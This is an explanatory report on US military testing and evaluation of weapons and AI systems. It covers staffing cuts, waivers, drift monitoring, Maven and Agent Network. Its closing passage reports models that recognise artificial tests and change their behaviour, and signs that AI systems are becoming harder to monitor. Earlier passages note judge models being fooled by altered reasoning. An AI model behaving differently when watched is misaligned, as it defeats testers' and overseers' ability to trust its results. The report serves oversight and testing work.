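In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large reduction in the test director's office. GAO found in June 2026 that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

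The office later recovered some posts. GAO's breakdown by area shows how uneven the recovery was:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

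The first column accounts for only 89 of the 126 posts. The rest may have belonged to two directorates that closed in the reorganisation, one of which handled emerging technologies. By January 2026 the cyber team had nearly returned to its old size, while the land team had about a quarter of its former posts.

The number of programmes under the director's oversight also fell, from 265 to 173 in the 2025 financial year, after staying between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. The office's reasons included finished tests, cancelled or merged programmes and its own decision that some programmes no longer needed oversight. Authorised civilian posts fell by a larger proportion, so the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four by January 2026. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military staff.

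Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less secure workspace for classified programmes. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Much of GAO's evidence about the reorganisation's effects comes from the remaining staff, who stand to benefit if the office grows but also know best which reports they no longer have time to read.

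The main danger is that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified this risk but did not confirm a case of it. The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because an undocumented shortfall would not appear in the records.

The cuts may also have weakened the director's position in arguments with the armed services. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals, and gave their role to lower-ranking staff as a second job. A service can more easily dismiss an objection from someone junior. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn these roles into more senior supervisory positions.

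Many newer programmes never come under the director's oversight. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a faster procedure for prototypes and quick fielding, skips some traditional steps. In February 2026 the director oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and staff worried that the services might use the procedure to avoid legally required tests. The procedure falls outside the director's explicit legal mandate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to change that.

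Outsiders have lost access to much of the director's work. According to the lawmakers' letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the director's office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. The lawmakers argue that Congress always intended these reports to be public, but the passage of law they quote requires only that the director give Congress an unclassified version, not that old reports stay online. Journalists and researchers had used the reports to compare a weapon's advertised performance with an independent test, and few other public sources allow them to do so.

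### Which test rules the Pentagon can waive

The Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on 9 January to speed up AI adoption throughout the armed forces. The memo's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute and meets monthly, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks".

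The board cannot waive the director's report on a major programme, because the law requires it. But most of the rules that make a test informative about a learned component are department policy, including the dataset rules described earlier and, apparently, the senior review under Directive 3000.09. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) shows that when a programme buys targeting software through the Pentagon's software procedure, the core instructions require a test strategy, but the specific advice on AI measures and operating conditions is in supplementary guidance. A programme could therefore keep the legally required test and drop the parts designed to reveal distribution shift or leaked data.

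The people who can waive rules work close to the people who write them. Hegseth placed the waiver team in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who issues the guidance on testing AI, has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025 instead of to the Deputy Secretary. If the AI officer's staff think a waiver would leave a system poorly tested, they may have to object to their own superior. The test director is outside this reporting chain, so the cuts to the director's office matter more.

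The strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions. A unit that counts how many launchers it destroys with and without a detector can learn how the detector affects its mission, which a score on stored images cannot show. But the unit needs comparable conditions and enough trials, and arranging these usually takes most of the time.

### The survey of ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published a second report, on how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, which included software that identifies targets and tools that help commanders make decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

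- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is the least worrying. Every weapon carries some risk in operations, so the four teams that did not report any may have looked less carefully. The third is more serious, because an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot promise that someone will notice when its performance falls. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and their teams may not have decided yet whether to monitor the system.

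Ten projects are too few to establish how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GAO also recorded what officials said about their projects and did not test the systems. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which the department set out in a memo but never turned into binding instructions.

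GAO's findings about staffing are better supported because they are simple counts. The division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. A council where the services could discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but AI officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

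### The dispute over speed

Hegseth and his supporters think waiting is the greater danger. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In January he argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This argument is serious, and defenders of testing sometimes answer a weaker version of it.

Delay also causes deaths, because a brigade without a surveillance drone sends soldiers to look for the enemy, and some of them are killed. Cautious officials compare a new drone with a perfect one, although the brigade's actual alternative is binoculars. Testing can also go out of date before it ends. An enemy that changes its camouflage every few months will have changed it several times during a two-year test programme, so the final report will describe conditions that have since changed. Finally, use in combat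 produces evidence that a test range can't, because testers don't know what the enemy will try next. Helsing improved the HX-2 after poor results in Ukraine, and the later drones did much better.

An example shows when this argument holds. Suppose a working detector would save three soldiers' lives a month, and a thorough test would take three months. A serious fault would lead to 30 deaths before the army noticed it and withdrew the detector, but the test would certainly find it. Fielding the detector now would therefore save nine lives if it works and lose 30 if it has the fault. The army should field it at once if the chance of a serious fault is below about 23% (9 ÷ (9 + 30)), and test it first if the chance is higher.

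That threshold depends on how good the test is and how quickly soldiers would notice a fault. If the test would miss a third of serious faults, waiting for it is worth less, and the threshold rises to 31%. If soldiers would discover the fault after nine deaths, the threshold rises to 50%. But if the fault is hard to see in combat and causes 90 deaths, the threshold falls to 9%. The argument for speed is therefore strongest for equipment that fails visibly, such as a drone that won't launch from its catapult. It is weaker for a detector that misses vehicles, because the patrol doesn't know what it missed.

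The calculation also needs an estimate of the chance of a serious fault, which is hard to make without testing. The supplier will usually give a low figure. Someone independent has to check it, even if the army then decides to accept the risk.

Former test directors have replied that testing is blamed for delays it does not cause. J. Michael Gilmore, test director from 2009 to 2017, argued that programmes slip mostly because tests reveal faults that engineers then have to fix. Skipping the test leaves the fault for soldiers to find. This is a good answer to the complaint that testers are slow, but it doesn't settle whether a faulty drone might still be better than none. In the lawmakers' letter, an unnamed former official from Donald Trump's administration adds the practical objection that an office with "a couple of handfuls of people" could not do everything the law requires of it.

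Cutting the director's office may not save much time. The services' own agencies run the operational tests, while the director's staff review their plans and results. With fewer reviewers, each plan might wait longer for approval or get approval from someone who doesn't understand electronic warfare, and neither would shorten the test itself. Kapusta and colleagues blame the slow adoption of AI partly on uncertainty about requirements, testing and assurance, and expect clear and consistent requirements to speed it up. If they are right, a supplier that knows early what evidence it must produce, and by when, may move faster than one that hopes for a waiver.

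Testers can also work faster without giving up their independence. In December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not addressed any of the 13 by August 2026.

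## Keeping evidence valid after fielding

An approval can stay in force long after its supporting evidence is out of date. In the invented example, the army approved the detector because version 1.0 found most vehicles in one set of tests. A year later, the army may be using a different version with a different camera against an enemy with better camouflage, and nobody may have decided that the old tests no longer count.

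### How evidence goes out of date

Test evidence most clearly stops applying when the model is replaced by a new version. If the maker retrains the detector on winter images and ships version 1.1, the result of 564 finds out of 600 describes a version the army no longer uses. A change in the model's inputs can have the same effect, even if the model stays the same. A software update may sharpen the camera's pictures, or an intelligence system may lose one satellite feed and gain another with a different resolution. The Department of Defense's manual for the operational testing of AI therefore requires a programme's test strategy to list the measures that testers will have to repeat in service because of new sensors, data or threats.

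The enemy can also make evidence obsolete without any change to the system. The detector's recall was 95% for vehicles in the open and 85% for those under nets, so it averaged 94% when one vehicle in ten was under a net. If the enemy puts nets over another tenth of its vehicles each month, average recall drops by one percentage point a month and is down to the promised 90% after four months, whereas the maker's original claim covered twelve months.

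A new use is easier to miss. An army that bought the detector to cue analysts might later connect its alerts directly to an artillery battery, and the unit might see this as just a quicker way of working. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but analysts no longer reject the false alerts, so the original tests don't support firing on the detector's alerts.

### Version control and regression tests

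Version control means keeping a record of what is running on each machine. For the detector, that covers the model file, the alert threshold, the code that prepares the images, the camera's software and the onboard computer. For a language model, it also covers the developers' standing instructions to the model and the tools it can use. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, and to track changes through data and model versions.

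If a supplier hosts the model, the army may not know that anything has changed. The White House's policy memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define a material change, and an official can approve a change without testing it.

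A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to check that it still does what the old one did. Suppose version 1.1 finds 570 of the same 600 vehicles, six more than version 1.0. It may have found 26 vehicles that version 1.0 missed, and missed 20 that version 1.0 found. A split of 26 to 20 could easily arise by chance, so the new version may be no better overall. If most of the 20 new misses are air-defence launchers, the new version is worse for the brigade. Testers should compare the versions vehicle by vehicle and look at every new miss.

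Stored recordings make retesting easy, but they show last summer's vehicles. If version 1.1 passes, that is evidence that it has kept its old abilities, but little evidence of how it handles new camouflage. Testers also have to keep adding recordings that the developers have not seen, to prevent them from tuning the system to the test.

Full retesting may take longer than the schedule allows. Distinguishing a detector with 95% recall from one with 90% requires about 240 test vehicles, or six two-week exercises. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War says it wants suppliers' latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Testers could run only two exercises in that time, with 80 vehicles in total. They would have to rely mostly on stored recordings before a model enters service and on monitoring afterwards.

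### Detecting drift

Drift detection means trying to notice a fall in performance while a system is in use. The manual calls for "timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the inputs, but a unit can also monitor other things.

| What the unit measures | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as brightness and contrast | fog, a dirty lens, a new camera | a new decoy in familiar light |
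| Outputs, such as alerts per hour and confidence scores | a sudden change in what the detector reports | whether the detector or the enemy changed |
| Operators' corrections | a rise in false alarms | vehicles that neither the detector nor the operator saw |
| Results checked against the truth | actual precision and recall | anything that changed since the last check |

The first three are cheap and quick but hard to interpret. If alerts fall from ten an hour to six, the detector may have got worse or the enemy may have left. Operators' corrections are ambiguous too. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine.

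Only the last measure settles the matter, but it needs ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which is scarce in combat. Analysts who check alerts can estimate precision, but they do not see the vehicles the detector missed. To estimate recall, people have to search the video without the detector's help. If a patrol passes two vehicles an hour, a sample of 200 vehicles takes 100 hours of video, and the result still has a margin of error of three or four percentage points. The searchers will also miss some vehicles. An attack can destroy the evidence too, because it may be impossible to tell whether a burnt-out wreck was a troop carrier or a tractor.

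Units can get some ground truth in other ways. Each week, they can fly the detector over their own vehicles, whose positions they know. That would expose a faulty camera or a bad update, but not a change in the enemy's nets. When troops capture ground, they can compare what they find there with earlier alerts, although those alerts may be weeks old by then.

A unit also has to decide in advance what result will trigger action. The detector raised 1.1 false alarms per hour in its tests, and the claim allows two. At the tested rate, a brigade that flies 20 hours a week should expect about 22 false alarms a week. If it sets the trigger at 35 and the rate is still 1.1, chance alone would produce 35 or more in a week about once in three years. If the rate has risen to two, the brigade would reach the trigger in about four weeks out of five. These figures assume that alarms are independent, so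 a few flights over busy farmyards could also produce enough alarms to reach the trigger. It is therefore sensible to check a sample of recordings first, and to restrict the detector or go back to an earlier version if the check confirms the problem.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the trigger. Some monitors compare each week's performance with a running average of recent performance. If recall falls by one point a month, these monitors may never raise an alarm, because each week's recall stays close to the average. Richard and colleagues recommend using them to detect sudden changes and also comparing performance with a fixed baseline, such as performance at approval.

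The manual makes the programme manager responsible for a plan that includes the criteria for further testing after fielding, but gives no values for them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* traced an imaginary targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It found general support for monitoring, but only partial guidance on drift detection, performance thresholds and when to retrain. One analyst made all the judgements, so another reader might grade the rules differently. The gap is consistent with the GAO survey in which three of ten project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

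### Staged release

In a staged release, a new version goes to a few units first and to the rest only if it works there. Suppose an update makes the detector stop sending alerts on one flight in 50. If five drones each fly 30 times with the update, the army has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault before the other drones receive it. If the fault occurs on only one flight in 1,000, that chance is about 14%, so staged release protects poorly against rare faults. It also reveals little about conditions the first units did not meet, so a brigade that flies without jamming is a poor choice for the first stage.

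An even safer first stage is shadow mode, in which the new version runs alongside the old one but nobody sees its alerts. Engineers can compare the two on real patrols without putting anyone at risk. The army still needs a limited release afterwards to learn how operators will react to the new alerts.

Both approaches depend on being able to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode, and the manual requires test organisations to support ways of doing this. An earlier version comes with its own test evidence, but that evidence has aged too. If the army withdraws version 1.1 in November, version 1.0 will face the camouflage in use then, which may differ from the camouflage it was tested against.

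### An expiry date and an owner

Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, so a claim also needs a date on which it lapses unless somebody renews it. Richard and colleagues recommend governing doubts that testing cannot remove through expiry conditions and assigned owners. For the detector, the army might separate the parts of the claim that age at different speeds:

| Part of the claim | Owner | Expires after | Ends early if |
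|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 finds at least 90% of vehicles not under nets | head of testing for the project | three months | anyone changes the model, threshold or camera |
| The enemy's nets and decoys resemble those in the tests | brigade intelligence officer | one month | troops find a new type |
| Analysts reject most false alerts | brigade training officer | six months | spot checks show a sharp rise in approvals of false alerts |

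The dates should reflect how fast each thing changes. In the earlier example, the spread of nets used up the detector's margin in four months, so a monthly check of the enemy's camouflage would give the army time to react. The enemy could still introduce a new decoy the day after a check, so each part also has conditions that end it before its date.

The owner needs access to the monitoring data and the authority to stop the system's use. The army also has to decide beforehand what happens when the claim expires. For instance, it could allow the unit to use alerts only as hints until the owner renews the claim. Without such a rule, a busy unit will keep using the alerts as before.

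Change control plans, which Richard and colleagues mention, could reduce the work. They are used for medical devices and let an authority approve a limited range of future modifications in advance. For example, the army could allow the maker to adjust the alert threshold between two values after a regression test, but require a new application if the maker retrains the model. This works only if testers have already examined the whole permitted range.

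The White House memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for systems already in service. But War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum neither identifies an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to assurance.

### Language models in Maven

All these remedies are harder to apply to language models, which the American armed forces already use in war. In the campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026, they used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from Palantir that included Anthropic's language model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on people familiar with the programme, that the system generated hundreds of possible targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American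 and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

These numbers measure speed, not accuracy. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials think the AI systems largely performed as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, argues that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". The public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024 and concern objects in images, so they provide little evidence about how well a language model ranks targets.

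Maven also analyses the results of strikes. That could supply some of the missing ground truth, but if the software misidentifies a building before a strike and makes the same mistake afterwards, the strike will look like a success. Somebody would have to check a sample of the results against a separate source.

The model inside the platform was also due to change. Hours before the campaign began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it, after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Maven may keep its name and screens, but tests of Claude's target lists are weak evidence about the lists a replacement model would produce.

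### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Department of War announced a further step, Agent Network, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network is meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and builds on Palantir's work for Maven. The first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

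The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The announcement contains no test results, performance targets or test plan. The January strategy described a wide role for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. War on the Rocks reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, and had said nothing about their status.

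The Pentagon's December 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so testers cannot simply apply it to such a system. Its requirements for monitoring and versioning still make sense for agents, but they depend on testers being able to tell when the system has changed.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined how far existing test methods would work for agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. A dozen interviews with experts helped them interpret the results. They arrived at eight assumptions:

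| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| A few test cases can represent each kind of behaviour | an agent works out new actions as it goes |
| Testers can specify the inputs | an agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known | users can add tools, data feeds and other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
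| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays fixed | an agent changes its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | agents exchange free text, and sound individual answers can conflict |
| An operator can supervise the system | an agent may act too fast, or too obscurely, for a person to intervene |

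The fifth is the most serious for keeping evidence valid. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the system passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from the original observations. If it infers on Monday that a contact is a fishing boat, it might list the contact on Wednesday as a known fishing boat. The system now behaves differently from when it was tested, but its software is the same, so no rule requires a retest. Engineers could freeze its memory, but the navy wanted the system partly for its ability to retain information.

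The first assumption fails in a scenario where an agent proposes two reassignments of units within a theatre of war. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Under a conventional test design, both would count as "reassign a unit", and testers might test only the harmless one. Testers cannot list every reassignment an agent might construct, even though they can list every unit and data feed.

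In a third scenario, an agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders their priorities. It may be responding to new intelligence, as it should, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same in both cases. Lower levels then change their tasks to match, so a mistake can spread before anyone questions it. A monitor that looks only for changes in behaviour would flag the reordering even when it was correct.

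An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from an error will complete a 30-step task correctly only about 55% of the time. Real agents can sometimes correct themselves, and their errors are often related, so testers have to measure whole tasks rather than multiply the scores for single steps.

Supervision becomes harder as the pace rises. According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If each check took one person ten minutes, about 167 people would have to be checking targets at all times.

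### What testers can still claim

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims, covering the first seven assumptions, and identify methods that might support each.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions | scenarios sampled from those conditions | an enemy makes the conditions hard to define |
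| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks fine | a check of every step | slow and expensive at scale |
| Software checks the most dangerous actions against fixed rules first | rules that block an action without authorisation | a commander's aims are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | many runs from the same starting point | a stable average can hide unstable cases |
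| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | logs, replays and deliberate changes to memory | few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | tests that correct a fact and follow its copies | harm can occur before the last copy changes |
| Testing the whole group of agents reveals how it differs from its parts | the same scenarios with different arrangements of agents | too many arrangements to test |
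| Testers can observe what agents pass to one another | deliberately distorted messages | free text has no fixed format |
| They can trace a failure to its origin | known errors planted at handovers | an error can look like a valid message |
| They can detect new behaviour that arises only in the group | long-term monitoring | nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The third claim is probably the easiest to support, because testers can check a fixed rule directly. For example, a program might block any message to a weapon unless a named officer has approved it. This rule would stop an unauthorised strike, but not one that the officer approved because of a bad recommendation.

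Checking every step takes a lot of work, so testers may want another language model to do it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judging models' false positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore consider such judges better for sorting cases than for certifying a system.

Telling a real change from ordinary variation requires a baseline. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, including its original memory, and run it on a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy recommend different options in 8 of 100 cases, but the frozen copy and the fielded system differ in 25. Ordinary variation does not explain that gap. If everything else is the same, accumulated memory has probably changed the fielded system. The change may be an improvement, since the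 fielded system has more information about the current campaign, so a person still has to examine the cases where the two differ.

Groups of agents need tests of their own even when each member has passed. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail. Comparing groups is also difficult, because the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

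Under this approach, officials keep renewing the decision to field a system. A measured change in the system's behaviour could reopen the approval even without a new version. Richard and colleagues name the size of change required as a main unresolved question. If the threshold is too low, testers will spend their time on harmless changes, and if it is too high, a degraded system will stay in use.

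The paper has other limits. Its document review covers only public material, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Its interviewees were recruited through personal contacts. The paper infers the problems from the properties of agents, without testing any military system, so it gives good reasons to expect the eight assumptions to weaken but does not measure by how much. Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The paper also leaves the eighth assumption, human supervision, largely for later research, although the Pentagon relies on it heavily in its promises about Agent Network.

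Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI describes more capable models that notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour to suit what developers expect. Such a model's scores show how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves otherwise. Testers could compare test results with logs from real operations to look for differences. That may become harder, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Testers could also run a copy in shadow mode, giving it the same live inputs as the system in use, so that it has fewer clues that nobody will act on its answers.
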